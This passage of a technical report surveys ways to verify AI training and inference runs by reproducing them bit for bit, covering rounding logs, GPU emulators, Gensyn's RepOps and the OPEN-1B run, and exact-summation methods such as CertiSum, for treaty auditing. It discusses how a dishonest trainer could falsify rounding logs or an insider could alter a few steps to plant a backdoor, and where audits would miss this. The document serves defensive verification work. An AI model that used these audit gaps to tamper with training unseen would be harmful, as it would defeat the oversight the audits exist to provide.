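Srivastava and colleagues proposed the recording approach. In both the forward and backward passes, the trainer computes each layer in a more precise format than the model needs, then rounds the output to the model's format. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits, which the rounding removes. But if the results fall on opposite sides of a halfway point, they round to different values.

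Suppose a laboratory's machine and a member state's machine both calculate with six digits and round each layer's output to three. For one output, the laboratory gets 1.00499 and the member state gets 1.00501. The laboratory rounds to 1.00 and the member state to 1.01, so a difference of 0.00002 has grown to 0.01. The laboratory records in a log that it rounded this output down, and the member state reads the log and uses 1.00 instead. Both then start the next layer from the same number, so the difference can't build up.

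Following the log for every value would cause new errors. If the laboratory gets 2.00001 and the member state gets 1.99999, both round to 2.00, the laboratory by rounding down and the member state by rounding up. If the member state followed a log entry of "down", it would get 1.99. The laboratory therefore writes "ignore" when its result lies within a threshold of the rounded number. Setting the threshold requires knowing how far two GPUs' results can differ for each kind of operation.

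Srivastava and colleagues computed in FP64, a 64-bit format, and rounded to FP32. They trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. When they rounded without the trainer's rounding log, the runs diverged. In their unoptimised prototype, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

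Because honest runs now match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes. Each side hashes its checkpoints, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, the two sides work back down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs. With OPEN-1B's 810 or so checkpoints, that would take about ten comparisons.

The log is large. Each entry has three possible values, so five fit in a byte, and after compression the log took 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. On ResNet-50 the auditor used only about 25 of some 456 million entries per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones it would need.

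Srivastava and colleagues note that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take more than 140 times as much space as the log. That ratio depends on the batch size, because the log grows with the number of tokens and the weights don't. Their GPT-2 steps processed only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, an OPEN-1B batch of 4.7 million tokens would produce about 180 GB of log per step, more than ten times the size of an OPEN-1B checkpoint. OPEN-1B also has wider layers than GPT-2, which would make the log larger. If the original run was deterministic, the laboratory could avoid most of this storage by rerunning only the segments under audit and writing the log then.

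The precision requirement may be a bigger obstacle, because few laboratories would train a large model in FP64. A BF16 run already produces FP32 sums and rounds them to BF16, so a laboratory could in principle log the direction of those roundings without changing its arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues did not test this, and it would leave less room for error, because FP32 has only 16 more significant bits than BF16, while FP64 has 29 more than FP32. If the terms of a sum nearly cancel, so that the total is about 65,000 times smaller than the largest term, two chips' totals can differ by a whole BF16 step, which a log of rounding directions can't correct.

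A dishonest trainer could also write false entries. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use, and so knows which values will fall near a halfway point. With *n* such values, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models and keep the one it prefers. All of these models come from the declared data and settings, so the trainer can't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, though Srivastava and colleagues leave open what it could achieve. Their correction step checks only the direction of rounding, so an auditor should also reject any entry that overrides a value far from a halfway point, where honest chips would never disagree.

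They also left distributed training to future work. A log of layer outputs does not include the sums that an all-reduce computes across the network, so those would need to be logged too.

### Inferring the rules of a matrix unit

Srivastava and Boneh later worked on *Hawkeye*, which requires the laboratory to disclose only the type of GPU it used. Like Xie and colleagues, the researchers inferred the rules of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores from test multiplications and wrote a program that follows those rules on an ordinary processor.

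One test finds which terms the chip adds together before rounding. Each sum has 17 terms, consisting of 16 products and a running total. The researchers filled a group of terms with large numbers that cancel and made all the other terms tiny. If the chip adds that group on its own, the large numbers cancel before it adds the tiny ones, and the total is the same as if the group had held zeros. Otherwise, rounding loses some of the tiny terms and the total changes. They repeated this for every possible group. On Ampere, the A100's generation, the only group of more than one term that left the total unchanged was the running total with the first eight products. So an A100 adds those nine terms, rounds, and then adds the other eight products. The H100 adds all 17 at once.

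Another test shows why an emulator needs the factors of each product, not just its value. The researchers added 1.5 × 1.5, −1.5 × 1.5 and 2⁻²⁴ on the A100, which returned the exact answer, 2⁻²⁴. If the chip had first rewritten 2.25 in standard form, as 1.125 × 2, it would have had one fewer binary place for small terms and could have lost the 2⁻²⁴. Khattak and colleagues found the same behaviour on AMD's MI300X. When they added a few tiny terms to 2.25, the chip kept them if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but lost them if it came from 2.25 × 1.

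*Hawkeye* tested accuracy on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices, all of which matched in every bit. Its introduction claims a 100% success rate on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, but the paper reports only timings at that size. A large product is built from small ones, so the small matches carry over only if the processor combines them in the same order as the GPU's kernel. *Hawkeye* used its own kernels and leaves building the method into a whole model to future work.

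Random tests also miss rare mistakes. Khattak and colleagues' model of the MI300X's FP16 arithmetic matched the chip on a million random inputs. When they extended the test to 1.25 million, one result was wrong, and they had to add another rounding step. The corrected model passed 10 million. By their formula, it almost certainly errs on fewer than about 1.4 in a million such inputs. One 4,096 × 4,096 product takes about 4.3 billion of these short sums, so an error rate just under that limit would still produce thousands of errors per product. The true number may well be zero, but only a comparison on real workloads can show that.

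### Emulating a whole forward pass

Cankaya (2026) made that comparison for NVIDIA chips in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The paper covers inference (running a finished model), not training. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the intended use is for rival governments to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

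Cankaya first asked how much of the variation between runs is random. He ran unmodified versions of the common programs vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented GPUs, without turning on any deterministic settings. When he kept the GPU type, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing each matrix the same, repeated runs gave bit-identical results. The number of texts in a batch could affect a result, but the words in the other texts never did. Results from two A100s at different cloud providers also matched.

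Changing the conditions often changed the bits, but in the same way each time, because the library picks a kernel by fixed rules based on the matrix shapes. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

The only true randomness he found came from atomic additions in certain kernels that unpack weights compressed to integer formats. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave different results on every run with one kernel and identical results with another.

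He then wrote an emulator that runs entirely on a CPU. Its model of the Tensor Cores draws on *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* and on the work of Xie and colleagues. The matrix units were only part of the job:

- The GPU's special circuits for exponentials and similar functions can be off by up to two units in the last place. Cankaya recorded the GPU's answer for every possible 32-bit input, which took a 4 GB table for one function.
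- The compiler had fused a multiplication and an addition inside the attention kernel, and the emulator had to do the same.
- NVIDIA's standard matrix library is closed, and he saw no pattern in its choice of kernels. He used a query function in the library to catalogue the choice for each matrix shape.

He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. In the feed-forward block, it matched every intermediate value on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In one A100 test, it reproduced all 77.8 million outputs of a single matrix multiplication, each a sum of 2,560 products. That test covered some 25 billion passes through the matrix unit's adder, which is much better evidence than random inputs provide. The emulator also matched an attention block, on about 71 million values, and a complete forward pass on an A100.

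The remaining mismatch occurred on very short texts, for which the H100's library sometimes uses kernels from a proprietary family that Cankaya had not modelled. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication differed. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens, and pretraining normally uses much longer texts.

### What training would add

Cankaya's emulator would cover the forward pass, which is perhaps a third of the arithmetic in a pretraining step. The rest is harder to emulate because it uses more atomic additions, and no emulator can predict their order. On Hopper GPUs, some versions of FlashAttention-3's backward pass and some fast backward kernels for normalisation add up gradients atomically. The laboratory would have to train with the deterministic alternatives, which Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer.

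To replay training, an emulator would have to model every backward kernel in as much detail as the forward ones, along with the square roots and divisions in the optimizer. The all-reduce needs no new chip model, but the original order of addition would be as hard to reconstruct as in any other replay. If network switches did the adding, someone would also have to work out how they round.

Mixture-of-experts models look easier. Cankaya read the code of one and concluded that its router and experts use only operations he had already modelled, but he has not built that extension.

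Reproducing the original chip's rounding depends on exact records. For inference, the checker needs the GPU type, the weights, how the model was split, all software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass. An honest laboratory that recorded the wrong library version could fail the check. For training, the records would also need to include the micro-batches and the network library's settings.

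### Numerical traces

If the bits depend on the chip, the kernels and the batch size, a bitwise match gives the checker evidence for the laboratory's account of all three. For example, if the laboratory declared a batch of 32 texts but processed 33, the extra text could change the kernel's order of addition, so that the results for the declared 32 no longer match.

Some settings have no detectable effect on the results, even on identical hardware. Splitting a model into pipeline stages changed nothing, as in the earlier pipeline experiments. Batch size had no effect when the model processed input longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the library used the same kernels for every batch size. When the model generated text, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same results.

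Many more traces of a run's settings disappear if the checker replays it on another type of GPU. Cankaya measured this by changing one setting, replaying on the other type of GPU, and dividing the difference in outputs by the difference that the change of GPU causes alone. A ratio near 1 means the hardware difference hides the effect of the setting.

| Setting that differed (A100 and H100) | Ratio when reading a text | Ratio when generating text |
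|---|---|---|
| Method of compressing the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Kernel, with the same compression | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each matrix | 0.90 | not measured |

A checker with a different type of GPU from the original could catch a laboratory that used different attention software, but would need an emulator or GPUs of the original type to catch one that lied about its batch size. The comparison covered only one vendor's GPUs, and a replay on AMD hardware would probably hide more such discrepancies.

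Kernels that give the same result for any batch size, such as DeepSeek's, leave no evidence in their output of what the batch size was. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on a property the parties want to verify. A joint laboratory would probably prefer kernels without such dependencies, since its members mainly want to know that the weights are right, and fewer dependencies make a replay easier.

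### Other vendors' chips, and speed

An emulator runs on ordinary processors, so it matters which accelerators the laboratory used but not which ones the member state has. The rounding log, *Hawkeye* and Cankaya's emulator have worked only for NVIDIA GPUs. Khattak and colleagues and Xie and colleagues have modelled AMD's matrix units, but neither group has matched a whole layer. Khattak and colleagues also had no access to CDNA 4, the generation of the MI350X, so a laboratory that trained on AMD's newer chips would have to start by characterising them. None of these projects covers Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips.

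Emulation is slow. *Hawkeye* needed 41 to 53 seconds for one 4,096 × 4,096 product on an Apple laptop processor, or roughly 2.7 billion operations a second. A training step the size of OPEN-1B's takes about 45 million billion operations, if the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. At *Hawkeye*'s speed, it would take about six months. *Hawkeye* describes its program as a baseline and suggests that a GPU version would be faster. The AMD models are slower still, at about 13 minutes for a million short sums.

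Cankaya is more optimistic. He starts from a large server processor running at 60% of its peak speed and assumes that emulation is at least ten times slower than ordinary arithmetic. If it is exactly ten times slower, one processor would need almost eight hours for an OPEN-1B step, and a thousand processors could replay the whole run in about a month. However, no one has shown an emulator that fast, and a model that took a thousand times as much computation would need a million processors to finish in the same time.

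Cankaya proposes checking random samples. If 0.1% of a provider's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. This works for inference because each answer is independent and cheating is worthwhile only if it happens often. But an insider who wants to plant a backdoor might need to alter only a few training steps. If he altered one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, an auditor who replayed 810 at random would have a 1% chance of picking it.

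To replay more than samples, a member state would do better to rent or buy GPUs of the laboratory's type. It would have some choice, because the H200 and two versions of the H100 gave identical bits in Cankaya's tests. But the A40 did not match the A100, although both are Ampere GPUs. The state should therefore test the exact model before it pays for a cluster.

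## Fixing the order of every operation in advance: RepOps and the OPEN-1B run

Emulating a chip after the run is slow, and it works only if the auditor knows exactly what the chip did. The member state can avoid this work if the laboratory fixes the order of operations before training starts, using rules that many kinds of chip can follow. This slows the training run, because the laboratory's chips can no longer add numbers in whatever order is fastest.

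Gensyn's RepOps library (short for "reproducible operators") fixes the order of every operation in advance. The company introduced it in *Verde*, a paper mainly about settling disputes between parties who ran the same job and got different answers, and then used it to train OPEN-1B.

### The rules RepOps imposes

In a matrix multiplication, every number in the output is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute many sums at once and finish them in any order, but within each sum it adds the products one at a time, from first to last.

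This leaves plenty of parallel work if the matrices are large. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices involves 4.2 million sums, enough to occupy thousands of threads, but multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices involves only about 65,000. In the *Verde* tests, RepOps took about three times as long as the standard library on 256 × 256 matrices. On large matrices, it took about 35% longer on one NVIDIA GPU and 60% to 70% longer on another. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100.

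Those tests used FP32, which few labs would choose for a large model. RepOps is far slower than ordinary BF16 training, probably because BF16 lets the standard library use the GPU's matrix units.

RepOps also never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and it sets subnormals to zero. Its other rules deal with averages, mathematical functions and random numbers:

- To take an average, a CPU divides where an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a reciprocal, as Donaghy and colleagues found, so RepOps multiplies by a reciprocal on every chip.
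- For key mathematical functions, RepOps returns the representable number closest to the true value, according to Ortega, Decker and Boneville, in *Introducing REE*, a Gensyn post about a product built on the library. In the earlier example, two approximations of exp(0.48) rounded to 1.61 and 1.62. The true value is 1.6161, so only 1.62 is acceptable under this rule.
- An ordinary random-number generator updates an internal state with each draw, so the result depends on which thread draws when. RepOps computes the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*. A thread that needs the millionth number can compute it without the first 999,999.

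When chips differ in capability, RepOps is limited to what the least capable one can do, which is why it discards subnormals. A joint laboratory would therefore have to know which chips its members will use before it starts training. If a new type of chip forced a rule change partway through, the new rule would change the results of every later step.

Written rules may not be enough to fix the order of operations, because other software translates a kernel into machine instructions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* warns that a vendor's assembler may regroup additions if it classifies the change as safe. Some programs also leave the final translation to the GPU's driver, so a driver update can change the resulting bits even if the program hasn't changed. An auditor should therefore record the driver version and retest the kernels after an update.

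### RepDL, the open-source predecessor

*Verde* credits the idea to RepDL, a Microsoft Research library for training and inference that was public by 2023. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes the library's two principles as correct rounding and order invariance, which means that how the hardware schedules the work can't change the result.

The code for Microsoft's *RepDL* is open, so a member state could read every kernel, but its repository describes the project as for academic and non-production purposes. According to the comparison by Rhyner and colleagues, RepDL's published tests used only FP32 and included no figures for how much it slows training, so it is hard to judge whether a laboratory could accept the slowdown.

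### The OPEN-1B run

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text, using six servers rented in Google's cloud, each with eight H100s. The run took 29.5 days, with 27.8 days of training and the rest taken up by failures and engineering problems.

With 1.61 billion weights, the model is a small test of the method, but the run used a realistic recipe, with AdamW, gradient clipping and a changing batch size. Each step processed 3.1 million tokens at first, then 4.7 million for most of the run, and 9.4 million for the last 10%. The engineers increased the batch size only by raising the number of micro-batches per GPU, from 4 to 6 to 12, and kept each micro-batch at four sequences of 4,096 tokens.

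The model uses no dropout. Once the starting weights exist, the only random choices left are those that order the data.

Most of the matrix multiplications run in INT8, in both the forward and backward passes. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size. The longest sums, for the weight gradients, run over the 16,384 tokens of a micro-batch, so they stay below 270 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold about 2.1 billion. Because the sums never round or overflow, the GPU can add the products in any order on its fast matrix units without changing the result.

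Rounding to 8 bits loses information, especially when a few gradients are much larger than the rest, because all of them must then be rounded on a coarse scale. Before rounding, RepOps applies a Walsh–Hadamard rotation, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions that spreads a large value over many positions. For example, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying the same rotation to both matrices leaves their exact product unchanged. The rotation cut the typical error in the weight gradients from about 5% to about 1%.

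The backward pass of attention stays in BF16. The fast kernels for it use atomic floating-point additions, whereas OPEN-1B's kernel adds the gradients for the attention queries as 64-bit fixed-point integers, so the order of these additions doesn't matter either. Part of OPEN-1B's arithmetic therefore doesn't need a fixed order, although RepOps is usually described as a way of fixing the order.

An early run that trained in INT8 from the start became unstable. The spacing between 8-bit values is normally a trainable parameter, but AdamW changes every parameter at about the same rate, however small its gradient. The spacings drifted until they were too coarse to represent the weights, and after about 2,000 training steps the gradient of the first layers had grown past 1,000. Donaghy and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the spacings from the weights at every training step, which takes about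 2% of the step time. The standard remedy, rounding up or down at random, would have required a reproducible random-number generator inside the optimizer.

The INT8 attention kernel also returned zero gradients for the queries, which made the overall gradient rise slowly from about 116 billion tokens onwards. A laboratory that adopts RepOps should expect some similar debugging, because RepOps uses different kernels and number formats from those that standard recipes assume.

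### One order for the training text

For OPEN-1B, Gensyn set the order of the text before dividing it among GPUs. One random number generator picks which source supplies the next document. Other generators, seeded from the run's seed, the source's name and the number of passes so far, shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The software joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 inputs and the token that follows each one.

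The cluster then assigns the windows to the GPUs in turn. With 48 GPUs, GPU 0 gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on, and GPU 1 gets 1, 49, 97 and so on. Each step in the main phase uses 1,152 windows, or 24 per GPU, which each GPU processes as six micro-batches of four. An auditor with a single machine can therefore work out which windows GPU 17 processed at step 40,000.

The auditor can start from any checkpoint, because each one comes with a short record of how many documents the run had taken from each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, and any tokens left over from the last window.

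Donaghy and colleagues say that this lets a run continue on a different number of GPUs without disturbing the data. The run would still train on the same text, but the rounding would change, because each GPU in a cluster of 32 would receive 36 of the 1,152 windows instead of 24. To match the original run bit for bit, the smaller cluster would have to imitate the original 48 GPUs, as EasyScale does with its logical workers.

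### Replaying 48 GPUs on one machine

The OPEN-1B run adds up gradients in three stages. Each GPU sums the gradients from its own micro-batches, the eight GPUs in a server combine their sums in order of rank, and the six servers combine theirs by recursive doubling.

To replay a step, a single machine plays each GPU in turn:

1. It takes the part of GPU 0, computes the gradient of each of its micro-batches, multiplies each by 1/6 (in the main phase) and adds them up.
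2. It does the same for GPU 1 and adds the result to GPU 0's, then continues in order up to GPU 7. It multiplies the total by 1/8, which gives the average gradient for the first server.
3. It sets that average aside and starts on the next server.
4. When it has all six averages, it combines them in the order the cluster used and multiplies by 1/6. It then clips the gradient and updates the weights.

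Multiplying each micro-batch's gradient by 1/6 before adding the gradients together means each one is rounded separately. Rhyner and colleagues warn against this when the layout may change, but it does no harm here because the replay rounds the same numbers at the same points.

The fourth step is the hard part. Keeping all six averages until the end would be simplest, but each takes up about 6.4 GB in FP32, so Donaghy and colleagues combine them as they arrive. They use a stack, a list on which the program adds and removes items only at the top. Each item is the sum of the averages from a block of one, two, four or more servers. When a new average arrives, the program compares its block size with that of the top item. If the sizes match, it adds the two and compares the larger block with the next item down. This is like carrying in binary counting, where two ones in a column become a single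 one in the next column.

If two more servers join the earlier all-reduce example, the six gradients are *a* = 1.00, *b* = 0.004, *c* = 0.004, *d* = −1.00, *e* = 0.004 and *f* = 0.004. The machine keeps three significant digits.

| Server just finished | Additions | On the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | *a* = 1.00 |
| 1 | *a* + *b* = 1.00 | *ab* = 1.00 |
| 2 | none | *ab* = 1.00, *c* = 0.004 |
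| 3 | *c* + *d* = −0.996, then *ab* + *cd* = 0.004 | *abcd* = 0.004 |
| 4 | none | *abcd* = 0.004, *e* = 0.004 |
| 5 | *e* + *f* = 0.008 | *abcd* = 0.004, *ef* = 0.008 |
| End | *abcd* + *ef* = 0.012 | 0.012 |

The exact total is 0.016, and adding from left to right would have given 0.008. The replay has to match the cluster's wrong answer, 0.012, and it does because it adds the same pairs. With six servers, the method needs at most three averages at once, and the program writes the ones it isn't using to disk.

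Six servers leave a block of four and a block of two. Seven would leave blocks of four, two and one, and the published description is inconsistent about the order for adding them. The text starts with the largest block, but the pseudocode starts with the smallest. If the blocks held 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, and each sum were rounded to three significant digits, the text's order would give 1.00 and the pseudocode's 1.01. This makes no difference to OPEN-1B, where only one addition remains, but anyone who reuses the method on another cluster should follow the code that OPEN-1B ran.

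The replay also has to copy rules unrelated to rounding. One rule skipped five optimizer updates when the gradient norm exceeded 5, and it took effect twice. The largest gradient norm, 7.06 at step 247, did not trigger it, presumably because the rule did not apply during warm-up. An auditor who applied the rule from step 1 would get a mismatch even if the trainer had reported the run honestly.

At the speed of Gensyn's own servers, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a main-phase step and about 25 hours to replay all the steps from one checkpoint to the next.

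### What it cost

Donaghy and colleagues wrote the same model in ordinary PyTorch with BF16 arithmetic and timed both versions on the same batch. The table gives tokens per second without hashing. Its last column compares OPEN-1B's all-reduce between servers with NCCL's.

| Servers | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, INT8 | INT8 version slower than PyTorch by | All-reduce slower than NCCL by |
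|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8× | not needed |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5× | 1.13× |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8× | 1.59× |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2× | 3.54× |

The gap between RepOps and PyTorch narrows as the cluster grows because PyTorch gets less efficient, not because RepOps gets more efficient. PyTorch's GPUs finish computing sooner, so they spend more of each step waiting for a slow network. On a faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to 6.8.

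Most of the extra time comes from the kernels. The all-reduce between servers took 2.6 seconds of a step that lasted about 22. It was much slower on six servers than on four because six isn't a power of two, so the leftover pair has to wait for the block of four, combine with it and then send out the total. Eight servers might well have been faster than six. The gap between this all-reduce and NCCL's ring would grow on a large cluster. At roughly 0.6 seconds a round, as measured on two and four servers, the ten rounds for 1,024 servers would take about 6 seconds, while NCCL's ring took about 0.8 seconds on six servers and barely slows as servers are added.

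Hashing also slowed the run. At every step, the CPU hashed each GPU's share of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state, which took about 6 seconds regardless of the number of servers, or 21% of the step on six servers. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this time by hashing on the GPU. With hashing included, the run was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch, which could have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days.

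These ratios would be hard for EFAI's members to accept. If they used all of the 100 million GPU-hours a year under discussion for RepOps training, they would get as much training done as in about 15 to 19 million ordinary GPU-hours.

The INT8 arithmetic also seems to have made the model worse. Its loss drifted away from that of the PyTorch version, and after 400 billion tokens the two differed by about 0.2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the PyTorch version had the lower loss, OPEN-1B gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average. By the curve that Donaghy and colleagues fitted to OPEN-1B's own progress, lowering the loss by 0.2 nats would take about five times as many tokens.

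Fixing the order of additions should not by itself make a model worse. Gensyn chose INT8 because RepOps ran about 1.7 times slower in BF16, so the quality lost by using INT8 is an indirect effect of making the run reproducible. OPEN-1B scored lower on average than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, but OLMo 2 trained on ten times as many tokens, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the effect of the arithmetic.

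### Fixed order and low-precision rounding

Rhyner and colleagues object that fixing the order of operations can't give the same bits on different vendors' chips, because the chips' matrix units round low-precision products differently, as the earlier comparison of four chips showed.

The objection doesn't apply to most of the matrix multiplications in OPEN-1B, because they add INT8 products as 32-bit integers, which involves no rounding. Rhyner and colleagues accept that OPEN-1B reproduces its results across different hardware.

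Some floating-point matrix work remains, including the output layer, the attention scores and the backward pass of attention. Donaghy and colleagues do not say which circuits do it. But RepOps in BF16 was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one server, which suggests that it avoids the matrix units and uses ordinary FP32 instructions, which round as IEEE 754 prescribes. If so, the objection is about speed. Software can follow a fixed order identically on many chips if it avoids the matrix units, the fastest part of each chip, or uses them only on integers. A laboratory training in FP8 or MXFP4 on the matrix units would not get a cross-vendor match from fixed order alone.

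### Machines and models it covers

OPEN-1B used only data parallelism. To save memory, each GPU in a server stored an eighth of the weights and fetched the rest from the others when needed, but each matrix multiplication ran on a single GPU. *Verde* left other ways of dividing a model to future work. A larger model that used tensor or context parallelism would split many more sums across GPUs, and a reproducible run would have to fix the order of each. The auditor's machines would also need enough memory to hold the model.

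The audit software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's GPUs, and x86 and ARM processors. It doesn't support Google's TPUs or AMD GPUs, although AMD is a founding partner of the laboratory. A member state with only AMD accelerators would have to replay steps on its CPUs, which would be much slower, or have Gensyn write and test new kernels. The INT8 multiplications should be the easy part of writing those kernels because they involve no rounding.

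There is little evidence that the run can be replayed on other machines. Gensyn restarted it six times from saved checkpoints after problems and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. This tested only whether the cluster could reproduce its own results. Rhyner and colleagues note that the paper reports no replay on a different number of devices, although it claims that any number would work. No outside group appears to have published an audit of the run.

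### Closed kernels and a commercial interest

Donaghy and colleagues released the data, checkpoints, training code and audit software, but they describe RepOps as proprietary. That weakens the audit for a member state that can't inspect the kernels. If a kernel contained a mistake, or a deliberate change that took effect only for certain inputs, the original run and the replay would both use it, and their hashes would agree. A second library, written independently to the same rules, would expose the mistake or change. To write one, the member state would need a complete specification of every operation, including the order of each sum.

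Gensyn also earns money from verification. Ortega and colleagues describe a product that runs a model using RepOps and issues a receipt so that a customer can rerun the job and check the answer. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network of betting markets that uses this product to decide outcomes. The network uses its fees to buy back its cryptocurrency token. Gensyn therefore benefits commercially from the claim that reproducible training works. However, the cost figures are unflattering, and anyone with a supported machine can test the central claim on a single step.

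## Sums that come out the same in any order

The INT8 multiplications in OPEN-1B didn't need a fixed order of addition, because adding whole numbers in a wide enough format involves no rounding. Exact accumulation extends this to floating-point numbers by adding all the terms without intermediate rounding, then rounding once at the end. A list of numbers has only one exact total, so the number of GPUs, the network and the make of chip can't change the result. The difficulty is doing this fast enough to train a model.

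### Long accumulators and bins

Before large language models existed, the German mathematician Ulrich Kulisch proposed adding numbers in a long accumulator, a very wide fixed-point number with a place for every bit a term could have. With a column for every decimal place, 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 add up to 1.008 in any order, and the sum is then rounded to 1.01. For sums of products of FP64 numbers, Kulisch's accumulator has 4,288 bits.

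*Numerical Reproducibility for the Parallel Reduction on Multi- and Many-Core Architectures* (Collange, Defour and colleagues, 2015) made long accumulators practical for adding up a single list. Each thread keeps a few FP64 numbers that catch the rounding errors of ordinary additions, and only what they can't hold goes to the long accumulator. On long lists this was about as fast as ordinary addition, because both spent most of their time waiting for memory. With 64 processors, the best versions took 8% to 9% longer. But ordinary addition was two to five times faster when the data was already in the chip's fast memory, and up to 44 times faster when the numbers varied enormously in size.

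James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen took an approach that needs less computation. It gives up the exact total but still returns the same bits whatever order the numbers are added in. Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020) describe the version behind their library, ReproBLAS, in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*. The program cuts every number into slices at fixed bit positions and adds up each slice separately. Each slice's total is exact, so it is the same on any platform (*Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations*, 2013).

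The three-digit machine could use one slice for tenths and above, and another for hundredths and thousandths:

| Term | First slice | Second slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.008 |

Both totals fit easily in three digits, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The machine then adds the two totals, always in the same way, and gets 1.01. ReproBLAS normally keeps only the three slices with the largest values, so it loses some information, but the loss is the same every time.

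A running total in this scheme takes six words of memory instead of one. Adding each term takes about nine floating-point operations and three bitwise operations, compared with one operation for ordinary addition. An earlier version took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary addition. Whole scientific programs can be made reproducible with similar overhead. *General framework for re-assuring numerical reliability in parallel Krylov solvers* (2023) cites reproducible versions of an equation solver that had less than 30% overhead on up to 768 processor cores.

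Training is a much harder case, because a step computes billions of separate sums and relies on matrix units to add the products. Rhyner and colleagues report that ExBLAS, the library that Collange and his co-workers later built, multiplies matrices up to 16 times more slowly than an ordinary library. The all-reduce would also have to send six times as much data for every weight if each total took six FP32 words, and about ten times as much with a long accumulator that covers the whole range of FP32.

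### Why 4-bit products often add exactly

CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and NVIDIA published as a preprint in November 2026, avoids most of this overhead. When the numbers have only 4 bits, ordinary FP32 addition is often exact. CertiSum therefore uses the chip's fast matrix units, checks which results are guaranteed to be exact, and recomputes the rest.

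Each block of 32 MXFP4 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. The 4-bit values are multiples of 0.5 between −6 and 6, so dividing a block by half its scale turns it into whole numbers between −12 and 12.

The output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products *x*ₖ*y*ₖ, where *x* is a row of one matrix and *y* a row of the other (strictly, of its transpose). Blocks in a row can have different scales, so CertiSum uses half of the smallest scale in the row as the unit for the whole row. This gives

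*x*ₖ = *λ*ₓ*a*ₖ and *y*ₖ = *λ*ᵧ*b*ₖ

where the *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are whole numbers and the units *λ*ₓ and *λ*ᵧ are powers of two. The sum is then *λ*ₓ*λ*ᵧ times the sum of the whole numbers *a*ₖ*b*ₖ.

FP32 has 24 significant bits, so it holds every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but cannot hold 16,777,217. If

*T* = Σₖ |*a*ₖ*b*ₖ| < 2²⁴

then no partial sum can exceed the limit, whatever the order, and no addition rounds. CertiSum also checks that the units are not so large or small that a result would leave FP32's range.

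The test needs the absolute values because a partial sum can be large even when the total is small. The three-digit machine holds whole numbers up to 1,000 exactly. If it adds 600, 501 and −400 from left to right, it rounds 1,101 to 1,100 and ends with 700. If it adds 600 and −400 first, it gets the correct 701.

The condition is easy to meet when the scales are equal. A product of two whole numbers is at most 144, so 2,048 of them add up to at most 294,912, less than 2% of the limit. But if the largest block scale in each row is 64 times the smallest, a product of two large-scale numbers can be 4,096 times bigger, and a single block could exceed the limit. In 200 steps of training on educational web text, 99.2% of outputs needed no more than 24 bits.

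### Checking a sum without computing it

Calculating *T* for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead collects three statistics for each row while it converts the numbers to MXFP4: the sum of the absolute whole numbers (*L*), the largest of them (*M*) and the sum of their squares (*Q*). For any pair of rows,

*T* ≤ min(*L*ₐ*M*_b, *M*ₐ*L*_b, √(*Q*ₐ*Q*_b))

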